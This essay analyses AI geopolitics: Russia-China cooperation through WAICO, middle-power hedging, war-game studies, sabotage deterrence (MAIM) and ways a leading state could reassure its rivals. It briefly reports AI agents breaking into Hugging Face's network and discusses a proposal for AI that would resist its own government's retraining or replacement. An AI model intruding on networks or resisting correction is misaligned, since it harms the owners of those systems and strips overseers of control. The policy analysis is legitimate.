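Russia has more reason than most countries to want Chinese AI, because Western sanctions restrict its access to American chips and models. At the end of 2024 Vladimir Putin told his government and Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that develops some of Russia's main AI models, to work with China on AI. In July 2026 Maxim Oreshkin, a senior Kremlin official, signed the WAICO agreement, according to EIN Presswire's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment*. The Russian government then adopted it by a resolution that took effect on 26 November. According to Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, WAICO will help members share technology, run joint research and bring AI into industry and medicine.

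These are all plans. The clearest transfer is of openly available models. T-Bank, a large Russian bank, built its T-Pro models on Alibaba's Qwen, which it could download without needing anything from the Chinese government. Neither Putin's instruction nor the WAICO agreement is evidence that China has given Russia advanced AI chips, unpublished weights or training methods. Chinese factories supply electronics to Russia's arms industry, and some may end up in weapons that use AI.

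China has good reasons to limit the AI technology it shares with Russia. It doesn't have enough advanced chips for its own laboratories, and its companies risk American sanctions if they supply Russia openly. Chinese officials may also remember that Khrushchev came to regret helping China with nuclear weapons. But the two governments would keep military transfers secret, so the lack of public evidence of sharing is a better guide to commercial AI than to military AI.

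### Four strategies and the "swing states"

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four approaches for countries that cannot match either leader. These countries can specialise in part of the supply chain, align with one AI superpower, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several sources.

Specialising can make a state useful to both blocs. South Korea makes over 60 per cent of the world's memory chips, according to *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026), and both American and Chinese companies need them. Aligning with one bloc gives a state quicker access to AI but less control over it. Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment think Britain and Germany may need to align with Washington to get chips and data centres, but that their access then "depends on the whims of policymakers in Washington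 and Beijing".

Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea pool large training runs, computing and testing, while each country decides how to use the results. They would concentrate on hospitals, power grids, ports and other places where customers care who controls the system as well as what it costs. Governments would promise to buy from one another's companies, giving those companies a large enough market to raise money.

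Cost is the main obstacle. Brookings estimates that the effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, but the likeliest European and national sources could provide only tens of billions. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven large AI data centres, with at most 10 billion euros of public money. Five American companies expect to spend over $700 billion on investments of all kinds in 2026. Noetra, a Japanese project with 44 investors, plans to train models for robots on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so American export law could still apply to it.

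In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) suggests smaller partnerships in which each country contributes a part that the others lack. For example, French, Israeli, Swedish and American companies each contribute to the optical technology for AI chips. Such partnerships cost less than building everything together, but the American companies' role in this one shows how hard it is to exclude the United States.

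Tran studies the countries with the best chance of hedging, which she calls "technological swing states". They have real technical ability and room to manoeuvre, but cannot impose rules on everyone else. In her account, South Korea hedges by delaying. More than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024, and when Washington restricted chipmaking equipment, South Korea obtained waivers for Samsung and SK Hynix to keep supplying their Chinese factories. The waivers gave the companies time to adjust before making irreversible investments.

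Singapore works with each side on particular subjects, such as standards or data centres, without committing to either more broadly. India tries to change what the negotiations are about. When it chaired the G20 in 2023, it moved the discussion of AI from risk and security towards development, and some of its language on development carried over into later talks.

Tran calls the study an initial exploration and does not claim to show causation. South Korea's waivers also depended on American goodwill, and by mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might withdraw them. All three countries have since signed the Pax Silica declaration. They still trade with China, so they are still hedging, but none has stayed equally distant from both powers. Kazakhstan, which has much less technology of its own, has less to bargain with than any of them.

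### Does hedging get harder as the gap widens?

Experts quoted by Business Standard think that the time in which countries can choose freely is running out. A simple calculation shows why a growing American lead might have that effect. Let *L* be what American technology is worth to a country, *R* what Chinese technology is worth to it, and *H* what it is worth to have both. If Washington demands a choice, a country that obeys loses *H* − *L*, and one that refuses loses *H* − *R*. The extra cost of refusing is

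(*H* − *R*) − (*H* − *L*) = *L* − *R*

Suppose American technology is worth 10 to a country, Chinese technology 8, and both together 12. If the United States threatens to withdraw its technology unless the country gives up China's, the country loses 2 by obeying and 4 by refusing. If the value of Chinese technology falls to 5, and of both together to 11, the country loses only 1 by obeying and 6 by refusing. A wider gap therefore strengthens the American threat and reduces the loss from giving in. If Chinese technology were worth more to the country than American technology, Beijing would have the same power over it.

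The relevant gap is the one a particular country experiences, which may differ from the gap between the best models. A poor country that mainly wants a cheap assistant for its schools may value a free Chinese model more than a better American one. For Kazakhstan, *R* also includes Chinese trade and investment, if Beijing would withhold them.

Comparing chips with models supports the claim that hedging gets harder as the lead grows. The Emirates gave up Chinese hardware in chips, where the American lead is large. In models, where the lead is about half a year, buyers mix American and Chinese technology more freely. The Saudi company Humain has an agreement with Nvidia for advanced chips, and in September it unveiled a platform built on a Chinese open-weight model. Even in Japan, a close American ally, users will not reject cheaper Chinese models for low-risk work, according to Takahiro Tsuchiya,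 a professor in Kyoto.

The timing of events supports the claim less well. Washington's demand for exclusivity became public in August 2026, a month after WAICO was founded, when the gap in models was about the same as a year earlier. The demand seems more likely to have been a response to a rival organisation than to a growing lead.

Open-weight models also weaken the threat, because a country expelled from one bloc, or never admitted to the other, can still download them. To remove that option, Washington would have to ban their use in data centres with American chips and check that the ban was followed. But a wider gap would make the downloaded models a poorer substitute. It would also give countries less reason to hedge, since they keep ties with both sides partly because nobody knows which will win. If the gap became very wide, the leader might even stop caring who else its customers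 dealt with.

### When the two leaders talk to each other

The United States and China have also begun to cooperate. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. In its statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

Other countries could gain from this without taking part. If AI agents broke into a foreign network, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, a direct channel might stop the other government from treating an accident as an attack. That would make countries hosting American or Chinese data centres safer. Common testing rules would also help. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, has said that incompatible standards would be a challenge for the country's businesses, according to 商傳媒's *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織 專家憂恐引美國科技制裁報復* (2026). Washington might also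 press its partners less to keep away from WAICO.

Rivalry between the two blocs gives the states between them much of their bargaining power. Kazakhstan can attract investment from both sides partly because each wants to limit the other's influence there. If the two powers settled their differences, they would have less reason to compete for partners, and they might agree on rules that other states had no part in writing. António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, told the Shanghai conference in July that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

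The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in the 1960s, when they worked together on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty despite the Cold War. The treaty let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them and barred every other member from acquiring them. Many countries without nuclear weapons wanted the treaty too, because it made their neighbours less likely to build them.

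An AI equivalent might be a joint decision to stop publishing the weights of models that are very good at hacking. Criminals would find it harder to get such models, and governments that fear cyberattacks might welcome the decision. But it could also end the supply of new open-weight models near the frontier, which other countries rely on in case one of the two leaders cuts them off.

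## War games and models of a decisive AI lead

No government has yet faced a country with a decisive advantage in AI, so researchers have used role-playing games, written scenarios and simple mathematical models to study how governments would respond. The results show what players and authors expected rather than what states will do. They are most useful for identifying which assumptions lead to which behaviour, because people who expect a war and people who expect a deal often disagree about only one or two assumptions.

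### Games and scenarios

In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game, players act as governments and AI companies racing to build "radically transformative AI". *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions held over four years. In these sessions, countries that had fallen behind regularly went to war. Gruetzemacher's team, quoted in *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), explains that a country outside the leader's alliance could see the new AI as a threat to its existence, because no treaty would protect its independence afterwards.

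Players probably find it easier to start a war than a cabinet would. The game's premise is that transformative AI is coming, which a real government might doubt, and nobody dies if players misjudge how the leading country will respond.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, Chinese spies copy the weights of the best American model in February 2027. The American president retaliates with cyberattacks on China's leading laboratory, but they do little damage because China has moved many of its chips to a closed and heavily guarded site. The theft brings China close to the leader for a while. The United States then pulls ahead again because it has many more chips and its automated researchers soon build better models. Chinese officials discuss another theft or a move against Taiwan. The scenario assumes that the first theft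 succeeds. Its account of how the stolen model loses value is better supported, since any follower with far fewer chips would have the same problem.

The main assumption in Amadori and colleagues' *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* is that access to AI will matter more than nearly everything else about a country. If the best AI also produces the fastest improvements in AI, the leader's advantage can only grow. A superpower that is losing must then attack before it is too late or submit. Middle powers cannot compete. Unless they can persuade the superpowers to stop, they attach themselves to one and hope that it wins and treats them well.

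The outcome is much harder to predict if AI levels off before it can do most AI research. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* warns that even then, weaker AI might undermine nuclear deterrence, and middle powers would lose diplomatic leverage if companies based in the superpowers automated large parts of their economies. Because the model gives so much weight to one factor, it cannot show whether geography and old alliances would still matter. They mattered a great deal after 1991, when the United States was also far ahead.

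In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) consider four possible worlds. They distinguish them by how fast the best AI is improving and how much better it is than open-weight models and other cheap alternatives. They call that gap the "frontier premium".

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast progress** | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |
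| **Slow progress** | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |

A decisive lead would most likely arise in the scenario called Chokepoint World, where huge amounts of compute bring dramatic gains, laboratories learn to block distillation and protect their secrets, and the gap between American and Chinese models grows quickly. Washington then has the means and the motive to keep the best models from foreigners. Winter-Levy and his co-authors advise middle powers to secure a position in the supply chain that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off. They think such leverage would help in almost every scenario, but most in the dangerous ones.

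Researchers therefore expect different responses from different outsiders. They expect middle powers, most of which are American allies, to bargain. China and Russia steal or attack in these exercises because the researchers assume that neither could trust an American promise.

### The theft-or-attack argument

Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, and Futerman, of Oxford, make the most careful case that a bid for a decisive lead would be self-defeating. They start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, and ask what else would follow if those assumptions were true.

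1. The first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. This requires AI to improve too quickly for others to keep up, and to be able to overcome nuclear deterrence.
2. Governments act rationally, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence would mean.
3. A rival would therefore see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its survival long before the project was finished.
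4. If the rival can steal the research and the model weights, it can keep pace, and the United States loses its lead.
5. If the rival cannot steal them, it has reason to attack while the project is still incomplete.

An American project would therefore either lose its lead to spies or run a serious risk of war. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might use cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping that the war would stay limited. Tighter security could make such an attack easier, because it would probably concentrate the project in fewer places.

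They allow three exceptions. The rival might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. The United States might hide its progress, which they consider unlikely given the buildings, electricity and people the project would need. Or the rival might think it had a good chance of winning, in which case the race would be so close that neither side could afford to slow down for safety.

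The fourth step is weaker than it looks because China has far fewer chips, so it might steal everything and still fall behind. It would then have a reason to attack even though its spies had succeeded. The fifth step shows only that the rival has a motive to attack, and a government may have a strong motive for an attack that it knows would fail.

### Is the race a trap that states can leave?

Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence could hurt even the winner, which might suffer a war, lose control of its AI or fall under the rule of whoever controlled it. They therefore think it differs from a prisoner's dilemma, the model many people use for arms races, in which each side does better by building weapons whatever the other does. In their illustration, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

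With these payoffs, a country should hold back even if it doubts that the other will. If the chance that the other country holds back is *r*, holding back is worth 10*r* on average and racing is worth 2*r* + (1 − *r*). Holding back is better whenever *r* is above one in nine, or about 11 per cent, so inspections would not have to be perfect.

The conclusion depends on valuing a solo win at 2. If a government valued it at 12, it would race whatever its rival did, and the two countries would be back in a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which fear is enough to make a country race. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they don't, and they consider the two outcomes equally disastrous. They would go ahead, despite believing that they were endangering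 everyone.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses another game-theoretic model to show that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interest, but only under certain conditions. In both models, self-interest does not have to lead to a race, and whether it does depends on how dangerous leaders think winning would be.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Katzke and Futerman hope that trust and inspections would prevent a race. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the AI data company Scale AI, instead expect the threat of sabotage to prevent one. They consider a voluntary moratorium hopeless because armed forces want the capabilities it would ban and nobody could check who was complying.

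*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that any country trying to gain a monopoly on superintelligence should expect its rivals to wreck the project. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival could begin by spying, then steal weights or quietly corrupt a training run. It could move on to open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, and finally bomb data centres or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Theft is therefore an early step in an escalation that can lead to attack, whereas Katzke and Futerman treat theft and attack as alternatives.

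Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that the leader could protect itself from sabotage. Nobody can now defend a data centre on the surface against hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees could still get in. They think rivals already have enough means of sabotage for deterrence to exist today.

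They want governments to make the standoff safer by agreeing on what each level of attack would mean, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals inspect them. An AI inspector might examine the code on site and report only whether the project broke the rules, so that no human learned the project's secrets. A frightened government that could not tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one might attack computers used only to answer customers' questions.

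MAIM would be harder to make work than nuclear deterrence. A government knows when somebody has fired a nuclear missile at it, but under MAIM it would have to decide when an ordinary improvement in AI had become a bid for domination. It would also have to convince the leading country that sabotage would work. Secret sabotage causes less of a diplomatic crisis, but it does not deter anyone if the leading country mistakes it for a software fault.

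### Reasons to doubt that rivals would attack

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think many political leaders will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They find it hard to imagine either the United States or China starting a war over something that looks harmless, and they doubt that China is currently racing towards superintelligence. If they are right, the second premise of the theft-or-attack argument is false for now.

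Disbelief may not last, though. Amadori and colleagues warn that the uncertainty might not lift until the superpowers were too hostile to reach an agreement. A government that had ignored AI for years might then have a few months to respond, with no inspections in place and little idea of what its rival could do.

Progress in AI is also hard to observe. Satellites can count missile silos, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI has no comparable unit and that tests of its abilities are often inaccurate. A rival could see a data centre without knowing whether it ran a chatbot or a system that was rapidly improving itself. This uncertainty might prevent an attack by leaving the danger unclear, or cause one by making a harmless project look threatening. Spying would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues think that at most AI companies a single unknown flaw in the staff's phones or messaging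 software would be enough to let spies in.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that superintelligence would overcome nuclear deterrence. Rendall and colleagues summarise him as arguing that nuclear powers could take countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to defeat. If he is right, the leader never gains a decisive military advantage and the first premise fails. A rival with secure nuclear weapons might still become much poorer than the leader, but it would not have to fear conquest and so would have much less reason to risk a war.

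Nuclear weapons also protect the leader. An attack on American data centres would be an attack on a nuclear power, and no government could be sure that the war would stay limited. History offers some reassurance. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, and Soviet leaders considered attacking China's arsenal later in the decade, but neither country attacked. The United States did bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, when Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

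But states have sometimes accepted a real risk of nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and think a government would be most likely to take such a risk if it could see that its rival's AI was improving explosively. A rival might also choose a target outside the United States. An AI race would make a crisis in Taiwan more dangerous because so many advanced chips come from there, even if nobody planned to attack a data centre.

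Together, these objections make a deliberate attack on American data centres unlikely at present. Sabotage by hackers is much easier to imagine, because a government can start small, deny responsibility and stop.

### A worked example

An example with made-up numbers shows how the choice between waiting, stealing and attacking depends on security and on the leader's promises. Suppose a rival government values living under the leader's domination at 20 and staying roughly equal at 80. A failed attack leads to a war, which the rival values at −100. Spying subtracts 5 whether or not it works.

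If the rival waits, it gets 20. If it tries to steal the technology and succeeds with probability *p*, it can expect

80*p* + 20(1 − *p*) − 5

Theft is better than waiting if *p* is above about 8 per cent, so even a poor chance is worth taking. If theft works half the time, it is worth 45. If the rival attacks and succeeds with probability *a*, it can expect

80*a* − 100(1 − *a*)

The rival should attack only if this is more than it could get by waiting or stealing.

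| Situation | Best alternative to attack | Attack is best if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|
| Theft works half the time | Steal, worth 45 | 81% |
| Theft is impossible | Wait, worth 20 | 67% |
| Theft is impossible, and the leader's assurances raise the value of domination to 60 | Wait, worth 60 | 89% |

Perfect security therefore makes attack more attractive, because the rival's best alternative is to submit. The leader's assurances make attack less attractive. They also discourage theft by reducing what the rival would gain from catching up, so theft is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 25 per cent.

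These thresholds are so high that a government only fairly confident of destroying the leader's project would not attack in any of the three cases. The example also favours attacking, because it assumes that a successful attack brings no retaliation. If war were worth −1,000, the 67 per cent threshold would rise to 94 per cent.

The rival's doubt that the lead will become decisive matters just as much. Suppose it sees only a 10 per cent chance of that and otherwise expects to stay equal. Waiting is then worth 74, and even with perfect security the rival should attack only if it is 97 per cent sure of success. A government that considers superintelligence mostly science fiction is in roughly this position.

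### Would better security make countries race harder?

Good security widens the gap between winning and losing, because the winner keeps its lead and the loser can no longer catch up by stealing. Suppose holding the lead alone is worth 100 and the other values are as above. If theft is impossible, winning is worth 80 more than losing. If theft works half the time and spying is free, winning is worth 90 on average and losing 50, a difference of 40. Both governments would then have less reason to spend heavily or take risks to come first.

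Poor security could also make the race more dangerous. A rival that keeps stealing models stays close behind, and the leader can't spend months testing a model for safety without risking its lead if a copy is already running abroad. A thief might also be less careful with a stolen model than its developer. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, and it may depend on whether governments believe that winning the race would bring a decisive advantage. If they don't, better security mainly protects ordinary commercial and military secrets.

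Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep model weights away from terrorists while expecting the superpowers to go on spying on each other. A laboratory could aim for this with security that stops criminals but not the best state hackers, which is close to what the leading companies already have. But a government that stole a dangerous model might then lose it to someone worse. The possible effect of stronger security on racing is a reason to combine it with reassurance, rather than to leave the weights badly protected.

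### How a leader might reassure its rivals

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. They are not sure AI could provide that power, but fear of it might still lead a rival to start a war that would harm the United States. The United States could perhaps reduce that fear.

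They see two obstacles. A country's behaviour while others can resist it is weak evidence of what it would do once they can't. Its intentions may also change, since a new president could take office or the current one could be tempted by power. Public statements by American leaders have made both problems worse. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written of democracies using AI to achieve an "eternal 1991", and President Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins. An official in Beijing could reasonably take both as statements of intent.

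Patell and Guest use a small model to show why ordinary promises are weak. The United States knows whether it is aggressive or restrained, but its rival does not. The United States makes a promise, the rival decides whether to start a preventive war, and if there is no war the United States gains its decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. Let *V* be what an aggressive United States would gain from domination, and *m* what it would lose by breaking its promise. The promise restrains it only if

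*m* ≥ *V*

If domination means that a government gets whatever it wants indefinitely, the value of domination, *V*, is enormous, and embarrassment at home or abroad will not outweigh it. Spending money to show good faith does not help either, because an aggressive government would gladly spend the same money to avoid a war now and dominate everyone later.

The penalty would work better if other countries already held what the United States stood to lose. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could put many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. Losing the chips might be serious today but trivial to a country made rich by superintelligence. The United States might also use its new weapons to take the chips back, but it would have to capture them at the same moment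 as it attacked its victim, which is harder than doing either alone.

A more ambitious plan would make an attack impossible. The United States might build AI that refused to help with one, or weapons that could fire only after an enemy had fired first. Rivals would have to check that the restrictions worked, that nobody could remove them and that the United States had no secret systems without them. They would also have to worry about the next generation of AI and inventions that people could turn into weapons without help from AI. Developers cannot yet make their models refuse reliably, so no government could offer such a guarantee today.

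The United States could take some weaker steps now, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the published rules for its AI models, giving Congress more say over a first strike and letting more lawmakers see secret weapons programmes. Patell and Guest admit that new rules for AI-made weapons might alarm a rival, which could take them as a sign that such weapons were coming.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about a rival that has doubts. It may be unsure that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one or that it would use it, and it may expect to catch up later. The United States would then only have to persuade the rival that an attack was not worth the risk. In the worked example, assurances raised the value to the rival of living under the leader from 20 to 60. A promise of treatment worth 70 would do this if the rival thought the leader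 80 per cent likely to keep it and expected treatment worth 20 otherwise. A promise the rival thought only 50 per cent likely to be kept would still help. It would raise the value to 45, and the rival would attack only if its chance of success were above 81 per cent, compared with 67 per cent without a promise.

### Sharing the benefits

A leader can also make its dominance less unpleasant by sharing what AI produces. Aschenbrenner's deal with China and other countries is one proposal for doing this. "Chips for Peace" (2024), by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe, proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their own advanced AI, share its benefits widely and stop others from undercutting the arrangement.

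The leader can stop sending money, medicines or access to a model whenever it likes, as foreign customers learned in June 2026. Chips, factories and model weights on a country's own soil are harder to take away. A rival therefore has good reason to prefer a modest share that it can keep to a generous one that the leader can cancel. But providing these things also makes the recipient stronger, so the leader gives up part of its advantage.

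Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, has published a plan for middle powers such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and the EU countries. It assumes that American companies will probably build superintelligence first, but that the US government will need its allies' help to stay ahead of China. Under the plan, middle powers would use that need to demand access to AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces.

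Under the plan, middle powers could build leverage by hosting secure data centres, buying shares in AI companies, making those companies depend on customers in their countries, and building the factories and robots that AI needs to be productive. If most of the value from AI goes to the owners of factories, brands and expertise rather than AI companies, countries with good access to AI could stay rich without building the best models. The middle powers' strongest threat would be to sell chips and chip-making machines to China if Washington cut off their access.

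The countries that make the chips and the machines rely on American protection, so their threat to turn to China is hard to believe. A threat to delay deliveries to the United States might be more convincing.

Forethought also suggests "kill switches" that would let allies destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access once it no longer needed their help. Allies could then enforce the American promise. But Washington would have to give foreign governments the power to destroy its most important machines, and a spy or a false alarm could set the switches off.

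If the United States still pulled far ahead, middle powers would demand superintelligence that refused to attack them or interfere with their independence. Forethought advises them to press for this early, because their leverage will shrink as the American lead grows. The United States might give up little by agreeing, since it could still become as rich as it liked and has no great wish to rule Britain or Japan. But the plan's author considers it a serious problem that a truly binding restriction would have to survive attempts by the American government to retrain the AI, replace it or bomb its data centres. Americans would, in effect, have to hand military and political power to a machine permanently, which many of them would consider insane.

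### Could anyone believe a leader that no one can punish?

A leading country that no one could punish might still keep its promises. Patell and Guest think the United States would lose something by becoming a tyrant, since it could prosper without crushing other countries and might prefer to be admired. Rich, safe countries often have little interest in conquest. A rival that knew the leading country well and thought its political system was stable could reasonably put some trust in its promises.

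But a state that relied on Washington's promise would be trusting people who had not yet taken office. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI able to defeat foreign armies would also give whoever controlled it overwhelming power at home. A president, general or company executive might use it to seize the government that had made the promise, so even a sincere commitment would last only as long as American democracy did.

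A rival therefore has good reason to believe a promise that somebody can still enforce, but much less reason to believe one that depends on the leader's goodwill. Chips held abroad, foreign-controlled kill switches and nuclear forces that can survive an attack help because they prevent the leader from becoming all-powerful. The United States would have to accept these limits before its advantage was complete, giving up some of the dominance that makes racing attractive. Its rivals would have to stop racing too, or they could overtake a leader that had accepted these limits. As with the Baruch Plan, each side would want the other to take the first irreversible step.
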